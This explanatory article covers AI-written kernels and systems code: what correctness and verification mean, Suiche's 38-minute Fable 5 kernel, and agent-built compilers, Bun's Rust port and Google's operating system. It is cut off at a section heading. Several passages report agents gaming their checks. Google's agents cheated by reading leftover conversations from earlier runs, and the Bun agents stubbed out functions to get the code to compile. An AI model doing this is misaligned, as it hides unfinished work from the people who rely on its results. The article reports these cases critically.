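# AI-written kernels and systems code: the gap between generating them and verifying them

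## What do "kernel", "correct" and "verified" mean?

An operating system controls a computer's resources and shares them among running programs. The kernel is its core, and every other program on the machine depends on it. AI models can now write kernels quickly. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* (2026), a post on security researcher Matt Suiche's blog, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took a small Windows-like kernel from an empty directory to its first successful start in that time. Finding out whether a kernel is correct is a separate task that usually takes longer. Discussions of it can also be confusing, because "kernel", "correct" and "verified" each have more than one meaning.

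### What a kernel does

Processors run code in at least two modes. Ordinary applications run in user mode, where the hardware blocks direct access to devices and to other programs' memory. Code in kernel mode has no such limits. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) defines the kernel as the part of the system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, and notes that any fault in it can therefore undermine the rest of the system.

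Four jobs take up most of a kernel's code:

- Scheduling. A processor core runs one thread (a single sequence of instructions) at a time, so the kernel switches each core between threads many times a second. It saves the state of the thread it stops and restores the state of the next.
- Memory. The kernel maintains page tables, the maps that the hardware uses to translate a program's addresses into places in physical memory. Two programs can use the same address and reach different data.
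- Interrupts and traps. An interrupt is a signal from a device or timer that makes the processor leave its current work and jump to a kernel routine. A trap has the same effect, but the running program causes it, for example by dividing by zero or by making a system call, which is a request for a service from the kernel.
- Access to devices. Disks, network cards and screens each have their own control protocol. Drivers translate general requests such as "read this block" into that protocol.

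For example, when a program reads a file, its system call switches the processor into kernel mode. The kernel checks that the destination memory belongs to the program, and a driver then starts the disk read. While the disk works, the scheduler runs another thread. When the disk finishes, it raises an interrupt, and the kernel marks the first thread as ready to continue.

If the kernel's programmer forgot to check the memory address, a program could supply an address inside the kernel, and the kernel would overwrite its own data with the contents of the file. The hardware would allow the write because it comes from code running in kernel mode. Such omissions are common. Missing checks on user input were prominent among the design-level bugs that Klein and colleagues found while proving their own kernel, seL4, correct.

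### The trusted computing base

Heiser (2025) writes in *The seL4 Microkernel* that in privileged code "there's nothing to stop the damage". An attacker who can exploit a bug there to run their own code controls the whole machine. Security engineers therefore identify the components that must work correctly for the system to be secure, and call them the trusted computing base (TCB). A component is "trusted" in this sense if its failure would break the system's security, whether or not anyone has good reason to think it sound.

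A system's trusted computing base (TCB) always includes the kernel and the hardware it runs on, and usually a few privileged programs that run on top of it. Systems code is the low-level software that other programs depend on. Besides the kernel, it includes drivers, compilers, runtimes and cryptographic libraries, and much of this other code is also in some system's TCB.

The size of the TCB depends on the design. Linux is a monolithic kernel, so its file systems, network protocols and drivers all run in kernel mode. Heiser puts it at about 20 million lines of source code and estimates that it contains tens of thousands of bugs. Any one machine runs only part of that code, because many of the lines are drivers for hardware it does not have. A microkernel keeps only the bare minimum in kernel mode, which Heiser puts at about 10,000 lines in a good design, and runs other services in user mode.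 In a study of the Linux compromises classed as critical, Heiser's group concluded that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and made another 55% less than critical. The group builds microkernels, and its figures depend on judgements about how a hypothetical system would have behaved, but a reduction is what one would expect when less code has full privilege.

*Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* treats writing a driver as a lesser task than writing a kernel, because a driver plugs into a kernel that somebody else has to get right. That is a fair description of the work, but in a monolithic system the driver also runs in kernel mode, so a bad memory write from a driver can do as much harm as one from the scheduler.

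Two other kinds of program are also called kernels. A GPU kernel is a small program that a graphics processor runs in many parallel threads, typically to do the arithmetic of machine learning. A proof checker, the part of a proof-writing tool that accepts or rejects a finished proof, is often called a kernel too. Leo de Moura, who created the proof-writing tool Lean, uses the word in both senses in his essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). The difference matters when reading a claim that an AI has written or verified "a kernel". A faulty GPU kernel may ruin a calculation, but it does not manage the machine. A faulty proof checker may accept a false proof, which is serious for anyone relying on that proof but does not directly affect any running computer.

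### Booting in an emulator

Booting a kernel means starting a machine with it. A small loader program copies the kernel into memory and jumps to its first instruction. The kernel then has to set up its interrupt table, page tables, timer and scheduler before it can run anything else. An error in these steps often makes the machine hang silently or reset, because the software that normally reports errors is not running yet.

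Developers rarely want to repeat that on a physical computer, so they use an emulator, a program that imitates a complete machine, with its processor, memory and devices. QEMU, a widely used emulator, can restart the imitated machine in seconds and show whatever the kernel writes to a simulated serial port. A broken kernel can normally do no worse than stop the emulator. Klein and colleagues used software derived from QEMU to try out an early prototype of their kernel before they wrote the final version in C.

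"It boots in QEMU" means only that the code got through its start-up sequence on simulated hardware and then produced an agreed signal, such as a line of text or, for the 38-minute kernel, a particular exit code. The simulated devices don't always behave like the physical ones.

### Correct with respect to what?

Correctness is a relation between a program and a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do. *Design by Contract* (Gotshalks, 2009), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a one-line program that prints "Hello world" and describes it as neither correct nor incorrect. The program is correct if the task was to print a greeting in English, but incorrect if the task was to print the date.

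*Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (Meyer and Weber, 2025) describes a specification with two sets. The precondition, Pre, is the set of machine states from which the program has to work. The postcondition, post, is a set of pairs (s, s′), where s is a starting state and s′ is an acceptable final state for it. A program is correct with respect to this specification if, whenever it starts in a state s in Pre, it finishes in a state s′ such that (s, s′) is in post.

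Meyer and Weber illustrate preconditions with the square root. The postcondition is that the output squared equals the input, up to rounding, and the precondition is that the input is not negative, since no real number has a negative square. A program that returns 3 for an input of 9 is correct, and so is one that returns −3. Crashing on −4 doesn't make a program incorrect, because −4 violates the precondition. A user who wants the positive root has to add a requirement that the output not be negative, which makes the program that returns −3 incorrect even though its code hasn't changed.

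Ten years earlier, in *Theory of Programs* (2015), Meyer had considered whether a specification like the first one can itself be incorrect. A specification can be inconsistent, for instance by requiring a result to be both zero and one. But it can be called incorrect only by comparison with something else, such as the customer's wishes, and once those are written down, they are another specification at a higher level. At some point a person has to judge whether the top specification expresses what they want.

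The same definition works for a kernel, but because a kernel is not supposed to finish, the definition is applied to each entry into the kernel, from the system call or interrupt to the return to user mode. Klein and colleagues state their theorems about seL4 this way. The specification also has to be formal, meaning written in a mathematical language, before anyone can prove anything about it. Informal specifications leave gaps that are easy to miss. For example, a manual might say that a call to sleep for 10 milliseconds suspends a thread for at least that long, and a kernel that wakes the thread an hour later would still meet that specification.

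De Moura points out that a slow, obviously correct program can serve as the specification for a fast one. The task is then to prove that the two always give the same result. Many kernels have no specification this exact. Their developers work from hardware manuals, published standards, existing tests and the behaviour of earlier versions. Heiser writes that precise reasoning about correct behaviour is impossible when the specification is informal or missing.

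### Shown to have it, shown to lack it, unknown

Because complete specifications are rare, people often check one property at a time. In the Competition on Software Verification, an annual contest for tools that analyse programs automatically, each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer. The 2026 contest had 36,402 tasks for C programs, and *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists the six properties the contest used. One is memory safety, which includes never following an invalid pointer. Another is the absence of data races, in which two threads access the same memory at the same time without coordination and at least one of them changes it. The others are that signed integer arithmetic never overflows, that the program always terminates, that it frees all its memory before it ends, and that it never reaches a given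 function.

Most of these properties apply to any C program, whatever its purpose, so nobody has to write a new specification to check them. For the same reason, they don't cover what a particular program is supposed to do. A kernel could be free of memory errors, overflows and data races and still let every user read every file.

For any given property, either someone has shown that the code has it, someone has shown that the code lacks it, or nobody knows. The contest's tools report True, False or Unknown accordingly, and *Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024) lists the points for each answer.

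| Status of the code | Tool's answer | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to have the property | True | +2 | −32 |
| Shown to lack the property | False | +1 | −16 |
| Unknown | Unknown | 0 | – |

A wrong answer loses sixteen times as many points as a right one earns, so a tool gains from answering only if it is right more than about 94% of the time. Wrongly calling a program correct loses twice as many points as a false alarm. A right answer earns points only if a second tool, a validator, confirms it from evidence that the first tool supplies. More generally, a claim can sensibly be called "shown" when someone other than the claimant can check the grounds for it.

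"Unknown" describes people's knowledge of the code, which itself either has the property or lacks it, provided the property is precise enough. Precision can be a problem in C because, as Beyer and Strejček complain, there is no clear formal account of what C programs mean. C also assigns no meaning to some operations, such as signed overflow, and a program with this undefined behaviour may appear to work and fail later. One failing run is enough to move code from unknown to shown-to-lack, but successful runs move it to shown-to-have only if they cover every case.

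### Review, testing, bug-finding and proof

Engineers have several ways to check whether a program is correct. In review, a person or a model reads the code and looks for mistakes. In testing, someone runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A self-test is a test written by the author of the code, whether a person or a model. In automated bug-finding, software generates inputs or analyses the code until it finds a failure. *Evaluating Tools for Automatic Software Testing* (Beyer, 2026) compares, on 16,217 tasks, tools that produce tests to expose a bug or exercise the different branches of a program.

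The fourth, formal verification, means giving a machine-checked proof that a program meets its formal specification on every input and execution the specification covers. For large programs, people usually write the proof in a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, whose proof checker accepts or rejects it. Some tools can also prove simpler properties automatically, which is why the same contest can reward both finding bugs and proving their absence.

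Review, testing and bug-finding can show that code lacks a property, but only proof can show that it has one, unless there are few enough cases to try them all. As de Moura puts it, testing provides confidence and proof provides a guarantee. That guarantee holds only if the proof's assumptions do. Klein and colleagues write that verification "can never be absolute", and their 2009 proof assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct.

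Like "correct", "verified" is therefore incomplete on its own. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* uses it for the model's check that a second build of the kernel also started up. A paper on seL4 uses it for a proof that covers every possible sequence of system calls. Both uses are ordinary English, so a reader has to ask which property someone checked, by what method and on what assumptions.

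By the stricter standard, most software in use has unknown status for most properties, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Nobody has counted, but the history leaves little doubt. No operating-system kernel had a machine-checked proof of functional correctness down to its source code until seL4 in 2009. De Moura explains that writing proofs by hand is too expensive to do widely, and that most critical software works anyway because skilled engineers test it, review it and draw on long experience. The post on the 38-minute kernel calls an AI-written kernel "a booting artifact of unknown correctness", and the same was true of Linux when it first booted. Since then, people have used Linux for decades on a very wide range of machines and fixed many of its faults. That record, which a newly generated kernel lacks, is good evidence of how Linux behaves in ordinary use, but it doesn't prove any of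 the properties above.

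## What happened when a model wrote a kernel in 38 minutes?

In June 2026 Matt Suiche asked AI models to rewrite ntoskrnl, the Windows kernel, in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors common in C. He described the project, ntoskrnl-rs, in *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, published on 22 June. The post spread widely and some readers doubted it, so he replied to them on 26 June in *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*. The two posts describe in detail how the kernel was made, though they contradict each other in places.

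### From an empty directory to a first boot

Claude Fable 5 started by dividing the work into seven tasks. It followed the way Microsoft divides up ntoskrnl and put the tasks in order of dependency:

1. Set up the project, with separate packages for the kernel and for the code that boots it.
2. Write the basic data types and locks that the rest of the kernel uses.
3. Prepare the processor to handle interrupts and traps, and start a timer.
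4. Keep track of physical memory, build page tables and hand out memory on request.
5. Create threads, the scheduler and the events that threads can wait for.
6. Add processes, input and output, and an object manager, which keeps track of things such as devices.
7. Boot the result in the QEMU emulator and run its self-tests.

The order matters because a scheduler, for example, needs a timer interrupt to take the processor back from a running thread and memory to hold each thread's state. The model then worked through the list in order.

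| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:35 | The directory is empty |
| 13:46 | Trap handling is in place |
| 13:51 | The scheduler is in place |
| 13:57 | The model fixes a bug in how the kernel acknowledges interrupts |
| 14:05 | The model fixes a bug in how its tests imitate the interrupt level |
| 14:10 | The kernel boots in QEMU for the first time |
| 14:11 | All 14 boot self-tests pass |
| 14:13 | The model reports that it has finished |

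The kernel had about 5,100 lines in 27 files. The model created files 45 times and edited them only 18 times, so most of the code stayed as first written. Over the whole session it produced about 407,000 output tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Financial Express' *What coders built with Claude Fable 5 in 24 hours* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million tokens, which puts the cost of the output at about $20, excluding the cost of the earlier context that the model reread as it worked.

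The model wrote two sets of tests. Twelve host tests ran parts of the code as an ordinary program on the development machine, which takes seconds. Fourteen boot self-tests ran inside the kernel after it started. One checks that a thread sleeps for at least the requested time. Others check that memory requests succeed, that signalling an event wakes one waiting thread, and that a dummy device that discards its input accepts every byte written to it. The kernel then made QEMU exit with code 33, which means a pass. The model also booted a release build, because its heavier optimisation can expose existing undefined behaviour.

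Suiche was away for the next three and a half hours. When the session resumed, the model spent 13 minutes on a fault in the boot-test script that made a working kernel look as if it had hung. The script had started QEMU in the background, and QEMU tried to change the terminal's settings. Unix-like systems suspend background programs that do this, so QEMU froze before printing anything and a 60-second timer killed it.

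### The two bugs the model caught

The bug the model fixed at 13:57 concerned the order of two steps in handling an interrupt. The interrupt controller passes interrupts to the processor. After delivering one, it holds back others of the same or lower priority until the kernel sends an end-of-interrupt message.

When the timer goes off, the kernel may switch to another thread. If it switches before sending the acknowledgement, the half-finished interrupt routine stops along with the old thread, and the controller keeps waiting. The new thread then runs with no timer interrupt to stop it, so the kernel may never return to the old thread and send the acknowledgement. Sending it before any possible switch avoids the problem.

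The 14:05 bug involved the interrupt request level, which determines which interrupts a processor will accept. Windows code that must not be interrupted raises the level and lowers it afterwards. Each processor core stores its level in its own hardware register. The host tests couldn't use that register because they ran as an ordinary user-mode program, so the model imitated it with a variable.

The code kept the level in one variable for the whole program, but the tests ran on several threads at once. When one test raised the level, it rose for all the others too, and one of the twelve tests failed. The model then gave each thread its own copy, just as each core has its own register, and all twelve passed.

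Of the two bugs, only the acknowledgement bug could have hung the kernel. Suiche presents both as hard concurrency bugs on the kernel's trap and scheduling paths, but the interrupt-level bug, as he describes it, was in the stand-in that the model had written for its tests. The kernel itself uses the hardware register, which is always separate for each core. Fixing the stand-in made the tests more realistic.

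### What the kernel could run, then and later

The 38-minute kernel had no user mode and could not load external programs. Its threads and scheduler existed only to run its own self-tests. It therefore had no system calls and no untrusted programs to guard against, so mistakes such as a missing address check couldn't arise yet. The Windows kernel has millions of lines of code, and Suiche accepts that "an NT kernel in 38 minutes" is false if the reader takes it to mean Windows. The model wrote a small core with the same internal layout as ntoskrnl, matching it exactly in places where the hardware dictates the details.

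Most of the work came afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, took over and extended the kernel for about eight days. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* compares the two models' shares:

| | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | about 38 minutes | about 8 days |
| Turns (separate messages or actions) | 197 | 7,491 |
| Lines in new files | about 5,200 | about 7,400 |
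| Edits to existing files | 18 | about 1,290 |

The 38 minutes and the eight days aren't strictly comparable, since the eight days presumably include nights and breaks. Even so, Fable 5 wrote about 40% of the new code in 3% of the turns, and the rest of the turns were largely spent on debugging. The 38 minutes therefore leave out nearly all the effort of producing a kernel that runs other people's software.

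The extended kernel first loaded unmodified Windows drivers and exercised their timers and I/O requests, then gained a user mode. By 22 June three small Microsoft programs, `sort.exe`, `choice.exe` and `where.exe`, ran to completion. The Windows command prompt, `cmd.exe`, started and exited but couldn't yet run arbitrary commands. By 3 July the project had a new name, nanokrnl, and Suiche (2026) reported in *A Windows Kernel in a Browser Tab* that `cmd.exe` could list a directory and start other programs.

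The programs are Microsoft's own files, but they run on the project's own versions of two standard Windows libraries. When a program needs a function that these libraries don't contain yet, the kernel substitutes a stub that returns zero, and the boot log prints the function's name. The developers then write the missing function, and the program gets a little further. This is a sensible way to build compatibility, but it means a program can run to the end on a kernel that lacks some of the functions the program lists, as long as the zeros cause no problems on that run.

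Sending one command's output to another, as in `dir | sort`, still failed in July. Suiche traces part of the problem to handles, the numbers programs use to refer to open files and devices. Windows keeps a separate handle table for each process, but nanokrnl had one table for the whole system, so a number that one program was using for the connection could clash with the one for another program's console. Separate tables also help stop one process from using another's open files. A shared table is therefore a possible security weakness unless the kernel checks ownership some other way, and running Microsoft's programs one at a time would not reveal it.

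By then the kernel ran many more self-tests, and *A Windows Kernel in a Browser Tab, Part I*, Twinkle's companion post on Suiche's blog, counts 67 that pass at each full boot. The same post describes more demanding tests of nanox, the small emulator that runs the kernel in a web browser. The developers ran a real program one instruction at a time on both nanox and QEMU's processor core and compared the results, which exposed a standard instruction that nanox lacked. They could do this because QEMU provided the correct results. The post describes no equivalent comparison between nanokrnl and the real Windows kernel.

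Another bug appeared when the developers added code to save a copy of the kernel's memory after a crash. In *A Windows Kernel in a Browser Tab, Part III*, Twinkle explains that the kernel copied the data through a buffer that could lie inside the memory being saved and overlap the bytes being read. The emulator flagged this as undefined behaviour, which writing the kernel in Rust had not prevented. According to the same post, the kernel had never run on real hardware.

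### How far the account can be trusted

Nearly all the evidence about the 38 minutes comes from the people and models who did the work. The narrator of *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* is an AI agent that calls Suiche "my human". The post ends with a recruiting notice for Tolmo, a company that builds autonomous agents for security work, so Suiche has a commercial reason to present such agents well. The post also describes a project of "the last few weeks", but Financial Express dates the release of Fable 5 to 9 June, only thirteen days before the post. That is enough time for the first session and the eight days that followed, but little else.

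Suiche says the sharpest reply came from Maxime Chevalier on X, who asked whether Fable 5 could even output enough tokens for an NT kernel in 38 minutes, and how many times anyone could compile and boot it in that time. Suiche answers that 407,000 tokens is about 180 a second over the 38 minutes, or 130 if the later 13 minutes are included, and that this is fast but normal for a leading model on a long task.

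He also writes that almost all of this output was code, which is hard to believe. Dividing 407,000 tokens by 5,100 lines gives about 80 tokens a line, and an ordinary line of code takes about 10 to 20. On that estimate, the finished code accounts for at most a quarter of the output. Discarded drafts can't explain the difference if the model made only 18 edits. Commands and commentary would explain some of it, but most was probably reasoning that the model doesn't display. The figures in the first post support this. Of the 197 turns, 28 were commentary and 110 were actions such as writing a file. That leaves 59, which matches the number of reasoning blocks that the post says came back empty.

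Correcting the mistake weakens Chevalier's objection. If the code took between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, the model had to write only 22 to 45 tokens a second to finish in 38 minutes, which makes that time easier to believe.

Suiche replies that one boot takes about eight seconds, so a dozen would fit into two minutes. He adds that Fable 5 hardly needed them because it tested the dangerous parts on the host machine and then "booted once". There must have been at least two boots, since Fable 5 tried both a debug and a release build, but the difference is minor. Suiche's arithmetic is sound, and a 5,100-line core that runs only its own tests is much smaller than the kernel Chevalier seems to have had in mind.

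The posts disagree more seriously about how the model found its bugs. Suiche writes that host tests caught both. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* credits a test with only the interrupt-level bug, and describes the model correcting itself while still generating code. That earlier account seems likelier to me on the facts given, because a host test runs as an ordinary program, with no interrupt controller to hang. It could have exposed the acknowledgement bug only if the model had also simulated the controller, which neither post mentions.

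His reply to the sceptics depends on quick host tests having validated the dangerous parts before the first boot. If the model found the acknowledgement bug without those tests, neither post shows that they covered interrupt handling.

The claim that the model had "no prior solutions to copy" is also too strong. cl91's *Neptune OS*, a public project with files dating back to 2021, reimplements the upper layer of ntoskrnl on the seL4 microkernel. ReactOS, a free reimplementation of Windows, is also public, and Tom's Hardware's *Developer vibe codes Windows 11 alternative operating system* describes LiberNT, another AI-assisted system, which began as a copy of ReactOS. None of this shows that Fable 5 reproduced anyone's code, but it may have learned from earlier attempts at the same problem. Its reasoning blocks are empty, so there is no way to tell from them whether it did.

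Outsiders can check some of the story. Suiche gives a public address for the source code, and *nanokrnl* offers a version that boots in a web browser and accepts typed commands. This is good evidence that the later kernel exists and runs Microsoft's programs, but it doesn't establish how long the first version took or who fixed what. The best evidence for that would be the full session transcript, which the posts quote and summarise. Nobody seems to have published an independent inspection of the code, and Suiche's (2026) list of blog posts showed nothing more about the kernel between 5 July and early September.

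Suiche does not claim that the kernel is correct. When he asked Fable 5 what to work on next, it proposed loom, a tool that explores the possible interleavings of a program's threads, and Miri, which runs Rust code and looks for undefined behaviour. Suiche wrote on 26 June: "Nothing here has been fuzzed, model-checked, or run under loom or Miri." He added that the model had written its own tests, and that catching two bugs is no evidence that the system is correct. So the phrase "near-first-try correctness", from the same post, can only mean that the kernel passed those tests almost at once. The July posts on booting, console programs and crash dumps don't report any fuzzing, model checking, or loom or Miri runs on the kernel either. By then the two models had written more than twice as much code as Fable 5 produced in its 38 minutes.

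## What other systems software have AI agents written, and what was checked?

The 38-minute kernel was small, and the model that wrote it also wrote its tests. In 2026, AI agents wrote much larger pieces of systems code, some with better checks. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. Most of the projects below used dozens of agents at once.

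For three of the five main cases, the people who ran the project published a report. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a compiler that Anthropic's agents had written by early February. In May, Google (2026) announced that agents in its coding product Antigravity had built an operating system. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, into Rust.

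The details of the other two come from press accounts. Linuxiac, a Linux news site, summarises a technical report by Gregory Kurtzer on Ginux, a Linux-compatible kernel from October. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* covers a prototype operating system that Anthropic presented in November along with its model Claude Fable 5.2.

| Project | Size | Time and cost | Human role | Check that defined success | What outsiders can inspect |
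|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's C compiler | about 100,000 lines | 2 weeks, just under $20,000 | One researcher set the goal and built the tests | Existing test suites, and building Linux with GCC as a reference | Source code and its history |
| Google's operating system | not published | 12 hours, $916.92 | One request to a prepared team of agents | It runs Doom, and an auditing agent finds no cheating | A short video |
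| Bun in Rust | 535,496 lines of Zig, now about 780,000 of Rust | 11 days, about $165,000 | One engineer planned and supervised | Bun's existing test suite on six platforms | Source code and preview releases |
| Ginux | about 139,000 lines, including tests | 11 days, cost not reported | One developer set the architecture and acceptance criteria | Tests, and running existing Linux programs | Source code |
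| Fable 5.2's operating system | not reported | 8 days, cost not reported | One engineer set the task | It boots and its features work | A video |

### A C compiler with GCC as its reference

A C compiler translates C source code into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler can put errors into a correct program without anyone noticing, so compilers matter for security much as kernels do. To get a compiler, written in Rust, that could build Linux, Carlini ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel. Each copy claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the other copies' changes and then started again in a fresh session. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million.

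Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He argues that an agent will work towards whatever its tests reward, so a poor test leads it to solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known open-source programs, and added tests as he saw recurring mistakes. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks that each change had to pass.

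A test suite contains hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could take a different failure. Building Linux is a single large task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got around this with GCC, a long-established open-source compiler:

1. A script compiles most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler.
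2. If the resulting kernel works, the fault isn't in the files that Claude's compiler handled.
3. If the kernel fails, the script recompiles some of those files with GCC and tries again, which narrows down where the fault is.

Agents could then fix different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled two particular files together, and Carlini needed another round of testing to find those pairs.

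The finished compiler builds a version of Linux that boots on three families of processor. It also compiles large programs such as the PostgreSQL database, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's own "torture" tests. Carlini reports that it still relies on GCC for one early stage of Linux's start-up code on x86 processors, because that code has to fit in 32 kilobytes and Claude's compiler produces more than 60. The demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because Claude's own were still buggy. The compiled programs run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off.

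Carlini calls this a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access while writing it. Claude therefore couldn't look up another compiler's code, but it probably learned from some in training, since the source code of many C compilers is public.

Outsiders could read the source code from the start. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, published a review of it within about two and a half weeks. The programmer Simon Willison summarised the review on his blog and described Lattner as generally impressed (Willison, 2026). Lattner's main points are about engineering, and he thinks AI now automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. His favourable review is good evidence that the compiler is a real piece of engineering, but it doesn't measure how often the compiler translates a program wrongly.

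### Translating Bun

Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in Zig, a language that, like C, requires the programmer to release memory. Mistakes were common. Some code used memory after releasing it, released it twice, or never released it. Rust normally releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these errors, so Sumner decided to spend a week testing whether a model could translate all of Bun into Rust.

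Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, and the model was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. His post is therefore partly an advertisement, but it is detailed, including about what went wrong.

Sumner first spent about three hours talking to Claude to produce a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448, with about 64 agents running at peak. One agent wrote each piece of code and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that code which had compiled without errors gave a block of memory to a library for later use and then released it immediately.

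None of the translated code worked at first. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then crashes at start-up, then failing tests. When Sumner asked them to get everything to compile, they replaced some of the troublesome functions with stubs, and he had to tell the reviewers to reject these workarounds.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite. Its tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in. On Linux the suite runs 60,624 tests, which compare actual and expected results nearly 1.4 million times. Sumner merged the new version after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

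Even so, 19 known regressions got through, meaning things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. Sumner says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, an assertion states that something should be true at a given point in a program. Zig's assertion function evaluates its argument in every build, but the Rust version that the agents chose is left out of release builds. The argument of one assertion in Bun also added a file to a list that Bun needs to reload a changed page, so the Rust release build silently stopped adding the file.

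Another regression came from a placeholder. An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of the original 2,048 and left a comment that the real value would come later. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The smaller limit also exposed an indexing error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

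The team kept testing after the merge. A fuzzer, a program that generates unusual inputs to find crashes, has run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. About 4% of the new Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", mostly because Bun relies on C and C++ libraries. In those blocks, the compiler permits operations whose memory safety it can't check.

The translation also fixed old problems. Sumner counts 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version and are fixed in version 1.4.0. In one test that builds the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. Prisma, a company that had run into memory leaks and a connection fault, tried the Rust version on the same failures and reported that it handled them well.

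Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026) checked this independently, found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy, and concluded that the code was running on millions of devices. According to Sumner, start-up was 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Use on that scale would probably reveal any common crash quickly. But Claude Code uses only some of Bun's features, and on 19 July other users could still get the new version only as a preview. More regressions may well have turned up since.

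### Google's operating system and its critics

Google has published less about its project. The team asked for an operating system that could run FreeDoom, a free version of the game Doom, with its own kernel, file system, and video and keyboard drivers. A coordinating agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash divided up the work and started 93 others that specialised in planning, coding, reviewing or stress-testing. The run took 15,314 calls to the model and 2.6 billion tokens, most of which were repeat readings of stored context, output or hidden reasoning. Google's blog post doesn't give the duration, but MCP Directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) quotes a Google post on X that gives 12 hours.

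Google used an auditing agent to search the code for signs of cheating, separately from checking whether the code was correct. Google writes that when a task is too hard, models may hard-code the answer a test expects or write a mock-up that passes without doing the work. The first time the agents built the whole system, they finished suspiciously fast, and the team found that they had cheated by reading conversations left over from earlier runs. Google added safeguards and started again. The $916.92 covers the successful build, so it presumably excludes those earlier runs and the work of designing the agent team.

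The result is a basic system. Google says that it lacks floating-point arithmetic, complex multithreading and sandboxing, and that its code isn't as good as an experienced developer's.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues raised several objections within days. They consider the "single prompt" claim misleading because Google also says that its prompts ran to "many thousands of lines". In Google's post, that phrase describes the instructions for the whole team of agents, so the request for an operating system was probably much shorter. The objection still partly holds, because people put a great deal of work into those instructions and nobody outside Google knows how far they tuned them to this task. Google also opened the agent team to subscribers when it announced the system, so outsiders could try it on other tasks.

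They also object that Google doesn't define human intervention. The post says the system had no guidance or corrections from a person, but it doesn't say whether anyone restarted the final run, approved actions or made several attempts before one succeeded.

Rabanser and colleagues' objection about copying seems to me the most serious, because it affects what the demonstration shows. As Google points out, small operating systems are a common student project and many are public, but Google reports no comparison between its system's code and the public ones. Even without direct copying, Rabanser and colleagues add, such a task may be easy for a model that has seen many examples in training, so success is weak evidence that the model can write something new. Google hasn't released the code, the full instructions or the logs, so nobody else can make the comparison.

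Rabanser and colleagues do credit Google for publishing the cost, which many similar demonstrations leave out. They also accept the project as further evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck. A reader commented that this conclusion is hard to reconcile with their criticisms, since Google hasn't shown how often its agents got stuck. The objection is reasonable, because the project is evidence of long independent work only to the extent that one trusts Google's description of the run.

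Google doesn't appear to have answered these objections. In a post of 31 August, Google (2026) describes other projects by its agent teams but doesn't mention the objections. Google did check one of those projects much better, though. Agents wrote a processor simulator, and Google compared its timing with real hardware's and found an error of 0.71%. The simulator can also boot xv6, a small operating system used for teaching.

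### Systems that boot but lack basic functions

*VibeOS, an aarch64 Operating System built completely in Claude Code* describes a hobby system that boots on a Raspberry Pi and runs Doom, a C compiler and a simple web browser. Its creator wrote none of the code and says that they don't know systems programming. Running Doom tests whether the system can load the game, give it memory, read the keyboard and draw on the screen, but not whether it protects programs from each other. VibeOS has no memory protection or system calls, and therefore no boundary between user mode and kernel mode, so "any program can do anything".

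Vib-OS, a separate project with a similar name, had trouble with more visible functions. Its documentation listed a full graphical interface, networking and Doom. Hackaday reports that a reviewer got the desktop to load and some applications to open, but couldn't create a folder and found neither networking nor Doom. A commenter who identified himself as the system's creator called the reviewer bad and told readers to run it in QEMU. Hackaday also says the system was hard to start in a virtual machine, so the setup might have caused some of the failures. Still, the feature list in an AI-written project's documentation is a poor guide to what works, especially if a model also wrote the documentation.

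### Ginux and the Fable 5.2 system

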